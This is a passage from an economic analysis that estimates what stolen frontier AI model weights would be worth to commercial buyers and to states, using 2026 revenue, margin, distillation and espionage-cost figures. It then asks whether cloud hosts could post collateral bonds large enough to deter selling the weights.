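These totals include the cost of answering customers' requests. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so about 60% went to research. If that share still held, Anthropic would be spending about $12 billion on research computing every six months and OpenAI about $15 billion. OpenAI spent a tenth of its research computing budget on final runs in 2024, and a tenth of these sums is $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The 60%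 may be too high by now, since Anthropic's sales have grown much faster than its computing costs. Still, both methods suggest that the final run for a flagship model, the best a developer sells, costs about $1 billion and the research behind it perhaps ten times as much.

### Why a buyer would not pay the developer's bill

A buyer compares the asking price for a model's weights with what it would have to spend now to get something equivalent, so past spending does not set the price. If a developer spends $10 billion on a model that turns out worse than a free one, nobody will pay a coalition for the weights. Weights from a cheap training run are worth far more than they cost if the result is the best programming model on the market.

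A follower can usually do this for less than the original developer spent, because it can skip most of the failed experiments. Denain and Wu mention that it can learn what works by reading publications, hearing rumors, studying how a leading model behaves, or training its own model on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Just knowing that something is possible also helps a company decide where to put its effort.

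A company catching up with the leaders might save billions of dollars. Suppose the final training run costs $1.3 billion. If that is 9.6% of the company's spending on research computing, as at OpenAI, the total is $13.5 billion. At the 22.6% share of MiniMax, a follower, the total is $5.8 billion. But Z.ai is also a follower, and at its 12.3% share the total is $10.6 billion. Denain and Wu therefore treat the evidence that catching up is cheaper as inconclusive.

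Replacement cost is a firm ceiling on V only if a buyer can get the replacement at once. A company that needs six months to reproduce a model ends up six months behind and misses the sales in between. A buyer without enough chips or experienced researchers cannot reproduce the model at all. For these buyers, what the model would earn is a better guide to V.

### Revenue, share and margin

The best public evidence on earnings is Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to file before selling shares. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the amended filing gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. Sacra itself estimates that by the end of October sales were running at $80 billion a year, or $20 billion a quarter.

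OpenAI had not published a prospectus, so its figures are less certain. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put its annualized revenue in August 2026 at over $40 billion (about $10 billion a quarter), three times the rate a year earlier. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

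Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The weights can still be worth something to a thief despite such a loss, because the developer's costs include research on future models, which a thief does not need to pay for. For the same reason, the operating margins in Anthropic's prospectus are too low for estimating V. The relevant margin is what remains of revenue after the cost of serving customers.

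The prospectus gives a rough lower limit for the margin after the computing used to serve customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter. If all of that had gone to serving customers, 52% of revenue would have been left. In the third quarter computing cost $9.9 billion, which would have left 42%. Part of the computing went to research, so the true margin was higher. If serving customers took only half of the third-quarter total, the margin was 71%. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to computing does not establish a gross margin, which also subtracts any other costs of serving customers.

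Two outside estimates of gross margin are at the low end. Epoch AI cites a reported 40% for 2025. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated about 44% for the second quarter of 2026 before the prospectus became public. A 44% margin would mean costs of $6.5 billion, more than Anthropic's entire computing bill, so either other costs were substantial or PitchBook's estimate was too low. A range of 40% to 70%, with a midpoint of 55%, covers these possibilities. But margins can change quickly. Tully notes that at the end of 2025, Anthropic was still earning less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing.

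The last input is the share of revenue that comes from one model, for which there is only indirect evidence. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, finds that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Several models share that revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic's range in November 2026 included Sonnet 5.5 for cheaper work, Opus 5.5 for complex work and Fable 5.1 for the most demanding projects. The calculation below assumes that one flagship accounts for 40% of revenue, and also tests 25% and 60%.

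The weights file that a coalition steals may support more than one product. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to selected users. So a developer making this estimate from its own accounts should add up the revenue of every product that runs on the same weights.

### How fast a model loses value

A flagship model can be superseded within months. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, according to Nolan (2026), and expected to offer its more capable Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks. In less than six months, Opus 4.8 had two successors in its own product line: Opus 5, in use by mid-August, and Opus 5.5, on sale by November.

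Azhar's figure gives an estimate of how quickly customers move on. Suppose new models appear steadily and each one's share of the company's revenue falls by a constant percentage every month. If models older than six months bring in 20% of revenue, then each model's share halves about every 2.6 months, since (1/2)^(6/2.6) is roughly 0.2. Total revenue was also growing, by 47% in the third quarter, so a single model's revenue in dollars would have halved about every five months. Customers leave because the developer offers them something better, not because the old weights get worse, so a buyer that has only the stolen model might use it for longer.

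Competition would still push down the price a thief could charge. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost falls to a third in six months. If the thief's profits fell in step with this cost, a thief who took six months longer to get the model into service would lose two-thirds of its value.

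Anthropic's own price cuts look much smaller. Nolan reports that the prospectus attributes a $600 million reduction in revenue between the second and third quarters to discounts and lower prices on new versions. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. The two measures differ because Anthropic keeps replacing its models. Its customers pay slightly less for a better model, while the market price of last year's performance falls steeply. A thief has only the stolen model, so the faster decline is more relevant to the thief.

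Customers can also leave quickly. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic tells investors most of its revenue depends on usage and that long-term contracts do not cover much of it. Sacra puts the revenue under contract but not yet earned at $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than one quarter's sales, and notes that companies often shift work between Anthropic and OpenAI when a new release changes which model is best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slower growth in the third quarter with a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors'. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, leaves open the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is instead approaching saturation. If Mowshowitz is right, even a modest loss of position against competitors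 is enough to reduce sales within months.

A model loses most of its remaining commercial value once an equally good one is free. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of the largest, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and American computing companies such as Fireworks already offer it to customers. Anthropic has forecast how long open-weight models will take to match the best closed ones.

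*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, a 2026 blog post, reports Anthropic's statement in June that many other developers may have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and may release them without similar safeguards. This forecast covers competitors in general, and open models could take longer to catch up, but it suggests that a stolen flagship model would have little commercial advantage left after a year.

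These rates imply an effective sales life. If earnings halve every h months, their lifetime total equals 1.44 × h months of earnings at the initial rate. That is 5.5 months' worth if earnings halve every 3.8 months and 7.2 if they halve every five. Two quarters is therefore a reasonable middle value, with one and four quarters as the extremes. The earlier illustration, in which a model had an even chance of becoming worthless each year, made V equal to about 1.8 years of earnings, which is more than three times too long for a commercial buyer in 2026.

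### One model's contribution

The middle values give

$17 billion × 40% × 2 quarters × 55% = $7.5 billion.

This is what a flagship would earn its developer after the cost of serving customers. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $10 billion | $4.4 billion | $20 billion | $8.8 billion |
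| Share from one model (assumed) | 25% | $4.7 billion | 60% | $11.2 billion |
| Quarters on sale | 1 | $3.7 billion | 4 | $15.0 billion |
| Margin | 40% | $5.4 billion | 70% | $9.5 billion |

The low revenue figure is roughly OpenAI's, so the same assumptions put an OpenAI flagship at $4.4 billion. Sales life affects the estimate most, and a developer can see it in its own accounts.

The result ranges from $1 billion with all four inputs at their low values to $33.6 billion with all four at their high values. The high values contradict Azhar's finding, because a model cannot keep 60% of sales for a full year if models older than six months together have less than 20%. Assuming 60% for two quarters and 20% for the next two lowers the upper result to $22.4 billion.

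A developer's market value is a poor substitute for this calculation because it includes expected revenue from future models, which someone who steals today's weights would not get. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. PitchBook calculated that justifying this valuation would require yearly revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. Most of that revenue would have to come from models that do not exist yet.

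### What a thief cannot take

The developer's earnings come from more than the weights. According to Sacra, about three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 came from some 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000. Many large customers buy through cloud platforms and consulting firms, and they expect security controls and technical support. A seller of stolen access could offer none of this openly, and few companies of that size would risk sending confidential documents to such a seller. OpenAI's income depends at least as much on things other than the weights, since over a billion people use ChatGPT every week and most have no reason to look for an illegal copy.

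Some customers might be willing to buy from a thief. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion. That share roughly indicates how much demand a lawful seller would turn away if it could identify those customers. 6% of the $7.5 billion leaves $0.45 billion for a thief selling access covertly. This figure may be too high, because many of these customers may have broken only minor terms and would never buy from a criminal.

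The buyer would also need somewhere to run the model. Anthropic's prospectus says the company depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", and Forlini reports that Anthropic calls the market for it intensely competitive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will each have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, so a buyer that spent $38 billion would have at most a fifth of either company's capacity. Renting compute at short notice is expensive even for Anthropic, which attributed most of the fall in its third-quarter margin to short-term computing.

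A dishonest host already has chips, but it would have to take them away from paying customers to run stolen weights. It could also use them to run Kimi K3 legally, so the stolen weights are worth only the extra profit they bring over the best free model. That difference shrinks as open models improve. Anthropic's prices suggest how large it can be at first. Sacra lists Fable 5.1 at five times the price of Sonnet 5.5 for the same amount of text. If a free model were as good as Sonnet and sold at Sonnet's price, a host could earn a fifth of Fable's revenue on the same amount of text without stealing anything.

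A buyer that wanted the weights for its own work would not need to find customers. It would gain by saving on its Anthropic bill. No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the largest paid at most $3.3 billion, or $1.1 billion a quarter. At a margin of 55%, running a stolen copy for two quarters would have saved that customer up to $1.2 billion, assuming it used only the stolen model and could get chips as cheaply as Anthropic does.

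Established AI companies in countries where the developer cannot easily sue are more plausible buyers. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Based on the $105 billion a year that You and Bye report for the two in August, the six firms average about $1.8 billion a year each. If a stolen model doubled such a firm's revenue for six months, the extra profit at a 55% margin would be about $0.5 billion. This is close to the estimate for covert sales, although the doubling is only an assumption.

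### A low and a high figure

For a buyer that must work in secret or in a smaller market, V is therefore about $0.5 billion. In the running example, with three colluding hosts and a 50% chance of proof, each host would need a bond of about $330 million.

The high figure is for a large rival with its own customers, chips and reputation. It could use the stolen model to train one of its own and sell the result under its own name, so most of the discounts above would not apply. It might pay more than the $5.8 billion to $13.5 billion that reproducing the model would cost, because it would have the model months earlier. Its gain could approach the $22.4 billion upper result, minus an allowance for the risk of exposure and the profit it would have made from its existing models. Rounding down to $20 billion still gives a high estimate, since it assumes the rival gains almost everything a flagship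 could earn for its developer. The bond per host is then $13.3 billion.

If the hosts hold shares of all the developer's current models, V covers those models together. The middle assumptions then give $18.7 billion and the high ones $33.6 billion, before any discount. These figures will rise with revenue, so a developer should repeat the estimate whenever it gives the hosts a new model. If Anthropic's quarterly sales tripled to $60 billion and nothing else changed, the high estimate for one flagship would be $67 billion.

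Based on evidence from 2026, the $1 billion test value suits a covert commercial buyer, with some margin for error. The $10 billion value is reasonable for a large rival, although the high estimate is twice that. Commercial earnings do not support $100 billion for any single model now on sale. A buyer paying that much would need a reason other than profit, such as a government's interest in military or intelligence uses.

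## What a state might pay

A government might want a model's weights for reasons that are not reflected in a developer's accounts, such as breaking into a rival's networks or keeping up with its military research. No state is publicly known to have bought the weights of a frontier model, so any estimate has to be indirect. It could be based on what states spend on espionage, the research time a finished model would save, or the market price of what the model can do. These approaches give figures from about $1 billion to well over $100 billion, and each has serious weaknesses.

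### The budget of a top-priority operation

The American research organization RAND (2024) studied how developers could protect their weights and sorted possible attackers into five categories by the resources behind a single operation.

| Category | People | Duration | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | 1 | several days | $1,000 |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 |
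| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | several months | $1 million |
| Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 | one year | $10 million |
| Top-priority state operations | 1,000 | several years | $1 billion |

RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because a developer needs to invest about as much to defend against one as the other. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion report on protecting research know-how, uses the same categories and budgets.

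A state that spends $1 billion on an operation with even odds of success must value the prize at $2 billion or more, since otherwise it would lose on average. That gives a minimum value for the few targets a state cares about most, which may or may not include model weights. The categories also describe what attackers can do, so they set no upper limit on what a state would pay.

Even the minimum is uncertain. The budgets are round numbers that define categories, and RAND did not derive them from the cost of actual thefts. RAND also points out that a state with existing tools and staff pays far less for one more operation than for building that capability. If one more operation costs $100 million, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only $200 million.

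Timing is another difficulty. A top-priority operation takes years, while a flagship model can have a successor within six months. A state that starts such an operation is paying for lasting access to a developer and its future models. A coalition of hosts offers one file but can deliver it immediately.

### The value of months saved

A state whose companies are behind could value the weights by multiplying the number of months they would save by the country's monthly spending on AI.

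Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, covers 13 Chinese companies, including cloud providers, telecom operators and AI developers. It projects that China's investment in AI infrastructure will reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and $193 billion in 2027. It estimates US data center investment at around $800 billion in 2026.

The number of months is harder to estimate. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may trail their competitors by up to nine months. Anthropic similarly forecasts that many other developers may catch up with its Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at only about 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to report good news,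 but its figure is compatible with the others because a small difference in performance can still take months to close.

| Yearly spending | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2026: $139 billion | $35 billion | $70 billion | $104 billion |
| China, 2027: $193 billion | $48 billion | $97 billion | $145 billion |
| United States, 2026: $800 billion | $200 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion |

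These results are much too high because the spending pays for buildings and chips that a country would still need, and still own, if it bought the weights. The method also makes the same file worth nearly six times as much to the United States as to China, only because the United States spends more. It gives a value of zero for a country with no AI program, even though such a country may have no other way to get a comparable model.

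A better estimate counts only the spending that the weights would replace. By the earlier calculation, a follower would need $5.8 billion to $13.5 billion of research computing to reproduce a flagship model. This is 8% to 19% of what China spends on AI infrastructure in six months. The low and middle cases below use shares close to these. The high case assumes 50%, with no data to support it, to represent a state that places a high value on having the model sooner.

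| Case | Yearly spending | Months saved | Share replaced | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $139 billion | 3 | 10% | $3.5 billion |
| Middle | $139 billion | 6 | 20% | $13.9 billion |
| High | $193 billion | 9 | 50% | $72.4 billion |

The middle value is near the top of the range for reproducing the model because the share comes from that range, so the value is not independent evidence. The method does show how the value grows with the length of the delay and the size of the national program.

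Estimates of Chinese spending also differ. Goldman Sachs expects four large Chinese technology companies to invest about $100 billion in 2026, against more than $750 billion for five American ones, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*. Goldman says this comparison understates China's position. By mid-2025 China's data center capacity had reached 60% of the American level, because construction is cheaper there and the government directs much of the investment. Chinese planners intend to invest 2 trillion yuan (about $300 billion) in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Some of that probably overlaps with Rhodium's total, which includes state-owned telecom operators. If there were no overlap, the plan would add about $60 billion a year and raise the middle value to $19.9 billion.

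The lead also fades. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year and that better algorithms triple its efficiency over the same period. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly fifteenfold a year, or almost fourfold in six months. A state that ran the stolen model without building on it would soon be behind again.

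### What particular abilities are worth

A state may care more about a few things a model can do than about the general health of its AI industry. Finding software flaws is the easiest of these to price, because governments and companies already buy such flaws. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. Brokers have advertised several million dollars for rarer flaws, such as those that let an attacker take over a phone, so the table also includes $5 million.

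| Price paid for the weights | Flaws needed at $500,000 each | Flaws needed at $5 million each |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2,000 | 200 |
| $10 billion | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| $100 billion | 200,000 | 20,000 |

A capable model might find thousands of flaws, but they would not all stay expensive. A flaw is expensive because it is scarce and unknown to the software's maker. The model's developer and its customers have usually had the model longer, and can use it to find and repair the same flaws. A state would also run out of targets long before it had used 20,000 flaws of the most valuable kind.

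Cyber budgets provide a second check on what a state might pay. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. RAND also cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year. If a stolen model doubled the American program's output for a year, the extra output would have cost $3.7 billion to produce by ordinary means. These budgets are dated and leave out secret spending, but they suggest that a stolen model would be worth single-digit billions of dollars for hacking alone.

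Market prices can also understate what a state might pay. The price of a software flaw depends on what sellers will accept, and a government that used one to read a rival's war plans might gain far more than it paid. Other model abilities, such as analyzing intercepted messages or helping to design weapons, have no published price.

A state can also get some of these abilities by subscription, but the developer can then see what the state is looking for, refuse its requests or close its account. With its own copy of the weights, the state can remove the safeguards and work unobserved. The weights are worth most to a state for tasks that the developer would block, which are a small part of what a frontier model can do.

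### Cheaper ways to get similar abilities

The best-documented substitute for stealing weights is distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a large scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and conclude that it significantly shortens development and reduces the cost of training.

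The advisory comes from one side of a rivalry, and it gives no total for the money or months saved. But the data is clearly cheap. The agencies refer to billions of tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure usage. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, ten billion would cost $500,000, the same as RAND's example of a browser flaw. Even ten times that would be trivial next to the price of stolen weights. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

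The experts RAND consulted in 2024 seem to have underestimated distillation. They gave it a 40% to 60% chance of success in a top-priority state operation and 20% to 40% in a standard one, though they warned that this could change rapidly. Two years later, the agencies describe it as routine practice at six companies.

Distillation still does not give a state everything the weights would. The company doing the copying needs a capable model of its own to train, and it can learn only from the answers the developer's service gives. Developers can also make copying harder. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that today's gap between Chinese and American models reflects both China's own abilities and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. The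 post singles out distillation because its effect may be large and because American companies could limit it. If those companies succeed, the gap will widen, and a state that has lost its cheap substitute will pay more for the weights.

Free open-weight models lower the price in the same way. The security agencies report that Moonshot AI used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train the open-weight Kimi K3, so any government can get some of Fable 5's capabilities for free. Like a commercial buyer, a government would pay a coalition only for what the stolen weights add to those free capabilities.

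The state could also spy on the developer through a single employee, since the developer has a complete copy of the weights and the state would not need to win over three companies. RAND's experts gave bribery a 60% to 80% chance of success in standard state operations and more than 80% in top-priority ones. These figures are for a technology company with only basic security, and "success" means progress toward the weights, which may still be several steps away. The chance of getting a whole file from a well-guarded developer is surely lower.

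Suppose each operation costs $10 million and has only a 10% chance of success. Twenty operations would cost $200 million and, if their outcomes were independent, would have an 88% chance of at least one success. The true chance is lower because one failure would put the developer on guard. But a state could fail many times and still spend much less than $1 billion.

The option of espionage changes what a state would offer the hosts. Suppose the weights are worth $14 billion to the state and the hosts' offer will soon lapse. Espionage is worth 0.88 × $14 billion minus $0.2 billion, or $12.1 billion on average, so the state gains from buying only if the price is below $1.9 billion. If its espionage has already failed or would take too long, it will pay up to the full $14 billion, and a bond has to deter that sale too. Espionage therefore makes a purchase less likely without reducing the sum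 that V must cover. Distillation and free models do reduce V, because the state already has their benefits.

A state with legal power over enough hosts may not need to buy their shares, since it could secretly compel the hosts to hand them over. A bond meant to make selling unprofitable would not prevent this.

A shortage of chips has mixed effects on what a state might pay for stolen weights. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Z.AI has since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, and Moonshot AI has warned that losing this access could lengthen its release cycles from six months to more than a year. A country short of chips could not run a stolen model for hundreds of millions of people,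 which lowers the model's economic value, but an intelligence agency or a research laboratory needs far fewer chips.

The same shortage makes a finished model more attractive to a buyer that lacks the chips to train its own. If the weights saved 12 months instead of six, the middle value would double to $27.8 billion. A government that cannot legally buy the chips it wants also gives up less by spending money on weights.

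### What could raise a state's offer

Unlike a company, a state can count gains that go to everyone else in the country. China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year. If better AI raised output by 0.1% for one year, the gain would be $20 billion, most of which the model's operator would never collect. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year. A state also has little to fear from a developer's lawsuit, can wait years for a return, and can credibly promise to reimburse hosts for forfeited bonds. It can therefore rationally outbid every commercial buyer, even if it is no better at using the model.

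A state that fears a rival's lead may also pay for weights it would hardly use, just so the rival isn't the only one with them. The argument for a very high price depends mostly on this motive. If a state believed that a rival's lead could cost it $1 trillion, for example through defeat in a war, it could reasonably pay $100 billion to cut the chance of that loss by ten percentage points. No data can confirm or refute such a belief.

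A state that bought the weights would at best match the developer's country, which keeps its own copy, and only until the next model appears. It would have to buy again every few months to stay level. It also could not pay to keep the weights from a third country, because the hosts could sell another copy the next day.

If a stolen model helps to build a better one, some of the benefit could last after the stolen model is obsolete. Suppose 20% of China's projected $193 billion for 2027 supports model research, and the stolen model makes that research 20% more productive for a year. The gain would be $7.7 billion. It could be much larger if each improved model sped up work on the next, but the country that developed the original would be using the same model, or a newer one, for the same purpose. Chinese companies already get part of this benefit. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax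 used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development.

A state interested mainly in research might prefer to steal know-how rather than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a model's weights give their holder an ability to use at once, while a new training method can improve several generations of models. The weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them. But know-how can leak through a conversation, and a state that can learn it from one researcher has less reason to pay billions for the weights.

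### Testing the $100 billion value

On this evidence, a state might pay about $3.5 billion to $70 billion for the weights of a model now on the market, with a middle value near $14 billion. This range is based on the time the state would save by stealing the model instead of reproducing it. The value of the model's ability to find software flaws should not be added, because a state that reproduced the model would gain that ability too.

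The high value is 21 times the low one, mostly because of differing assumptions. The share of spending that the weights replace varies by a factor of five, the months saved by a factor of three, and national spending by a factor of only 1.4. Only national spending is based on detailed company figures, and those are partly forecasts.

If stolen weights saved China nine months, they would have to replace 69% of its projected spending for 2027 to be worth $100 billion. That is hard to believe, because the weights don't come with chips or power stations. If spending grew by another 39% in 2028, the rate Rhodium Group projects for 2027, a share of 50% would be enough. A value of $100 billion therefore requires extreme assumptions today, but it might not for long.

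A $100 billion payment would also be enormous by the standards of China's own program, equal to 72% of the infrastructure spending projected for 2026 or a third of the five-year plan for computing networks. It would cover the research computing needed to reproduce a flagship model at least seven times, if the chips were available. Rhodium Group expects state-led investment to remain focused on chips rather than frontier model developers. Stan quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company cannot afford to train the largest models. If the government thought one frontier model was worth $100 billion, it would presumably have given DeepSeek, its best-known developer, the money to train one, although a chip shortage might partly explain why it hasn't.

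For these reasons, $100 billion is defensible as a test of an extreme case but not as an estimate of what a state would pay for a current model. The extreme case could be a government that expects a war, or a future model so far ahead that rivals cannot match it in time. With three colluding hosts and a 50% chance of proof, each host would have to post a bond of $9.3 billion at the middle value, $48 billion at the high value and $66.7 billion in the extreme case.

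## What hosts could post from their own balance sheets

If the chance of proving a theft is 50%, the test values of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion require bonds of $0.67 billion, $6.7 billion and $66.7 billion from each of the five hosts. The largest cloud companies earn $6.7 billion in two or three weeks, but that amount may exceed a smaller host's entire profit from the hosting contract.

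### Profits, cash and building plans

The table compares the three bonds with operating profit (profit before interest, tax and investment gains) from July to September 2026. The profit figures come from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) and Amazon (2026). Alphabet is Google's parent company.

| Host | Operating profit in the quarter | Days of profit for $0.67 billion | For $6.7 billion | For $66.7 billion |
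|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $45.9 billion | 1.3 | 13 | 134 |
| Alphabet | $40.6 billion | 1.5 | 15 | 151 |
| Amazon | $28.1 billion | 2.2 | 22 | 218 |

These companies already have plans for the money. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September, but after spending on data centers and equipment, its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍) adds that Amazon spent $75.9 billion of this in the third quarter and expects a significant increase in 2027. At the 2026 rate, the middle bond equals eight days of capital spending and the largest about 12 weeks.

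Alphabet is in a similar position. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus $9.1 billion, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Raising another $6.7 billion for a bond would have increased the amount it raised from investors by about a sixth. A $66.7 billion bond is about as much as Alphabet must spend on building in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan for the year. Its quarterly filing also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of them extending past 2031 (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

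Microsoft has more room to post a bond. Its operating cash flow for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 was $58 billion (杨, 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*), and its capital spending was under $50 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). That left at least $8 billion before the $10.2 billion it paid shareholders in dividends and share repurchases.

At the end of September 2025, each of the three hosts reported between $90 billion and $105 billion in cash and short-term investments. The largest bond would have taken roughly two-thirds of a host's holdings, and the middle one about 7%.

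Smaller hosts have much less freedom. Oracle reported more than $100 billion of debt in late 2025 and was spending more on data centers than its operations brought in. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, has bought much of its hardware with loans secured on the chips and on its customers' contracts. Lenders often limit the assets a borrower can pledge to others, or require it to keep a minimum amount of cash. A host with such loans might need its lenders' permission to post a bond. It could ask a bank to guarantee the bond instead, but the bank would count the guarantee as part of the host's debt.

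A bond can also exceed the profit a host would earn from the contract. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, report that Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a smaller cloud company. If Akamai matched the 39% operating margin of Amazon's cloud business, it would earn $4.5 billion over the whole contract, but it would have to set aside $6.7 billion to get the contract.

### Why market value is not collateral

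Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are each worth trillions of dollars, far more than the largest bond, but they cannot put most of that value in escrow because it consists of profits that investors expect in future years. A company can raise cash by selling new shares, but the $12.4 billion Alphabet raised this way is less than a fifth of the largest bond.

Total assets are also a poor guide to what a host could post. A cloud company's assets are mostly buildings, chips and power equipment, and many of them are in use for other customers. A developer that seized a data center after a leak might be seizing the machines that run its own model, and would then have to find someone to operate them. Specialized equipment also sells for less than its book value when it is sold quickly.

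Shares and notes are easier to hand over, but their value can be uncertain. Amazon owns Anthropic notes that it can convert into shares under certain conditions. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the two companies' valuations of these notes differ by $15.7 billion, more than twice the middle bond. An arbiter holding the notes would not know how much collateral it had. A serious leak would also reduce the value of a bond made up of the developer's own securities, just when the developer wanted to collect it.

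### Penalties beyond a host's means

A contractual penalty larger than any bond the host can post adds little deterrence, for a reason the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his model, a person can spend x on care to reduce q(x), the probability of an accident that does harm h. A person who must pay for all the harm minimizes x + q(x)h, but one who owns only w, less than h, minimizes x + q(x)w. Someone with $2 billion who could cause $20 billion of harm is therefore only as careful as if the harm were $2 billion.

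The same limit applies to a deliberate theft. A host that can lose at most W treats any larger penalty as if it were W. Penalties can deter a coalition of three hosts only if the value of the theft to the buyer is no more than the chance of proof times the sum of the three limits. If each host can lose $2 billion and the chance of proof is 50%, the most that value can be is $3 billion, even if the contract sets a penalty of $100 billion for each host.

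Putting cash in escrow does not fully solve Shavell's problem if the host borrowed the cash. Suppose a host's owners have $3 billion invested in it, and the host borrows $6.7 billion to post the bond. Forfeiture would bankrupt the host, and the owners would lose their $3 billion and the lenders the other $3.7 billion. The bond therefore deters the owners only as much as a $3 billion bond would, and three such hosts could profitably sell the weights for anything above $4.5 billion. The lenders have a reason to watch the host closely, but they are no better placed than the developer to notice a secret sale. A developer should compare the bond with the host's equity as well as its cash. It should also require the parent company to sign, or a rich host could contract through a subsidiary that owns very little.

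### Moving the burden to richer hosts

If some hosts cannot post an equal bond, the others can post more. Lin and colleagues' linear program gives the cheapest division once a ceiling is added for each host with limited means. In the middle case, any three hosts must together have at least $20 billion at stake. The next table shows the result when some of the five hosts can post no more than $2 billion each.

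| Hosts limited to $2 billion | Bond for each of the others | Total for five hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
| One | $9 billion | $38 billion |
| Two | $16 billion | $52 billion |
| Three | no amount is enough | none |

If two hosts are poor, each of the other three has to make up the shortfall alone, because the two poor hosts might recruit any of them. If the other three are Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, $16 billion each is 32, 36 and 52 days of operating profit, respectively. They could raise that much, but they would be posting extra because their smaller competitors cannot, and they would probably want the developer to pay for that.

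With three poor hosts, the program has no solution, because those three can rebuild the model among themselves no matter how much the two rich hosts post. A developer in this position has to change who can rebuild the weights.

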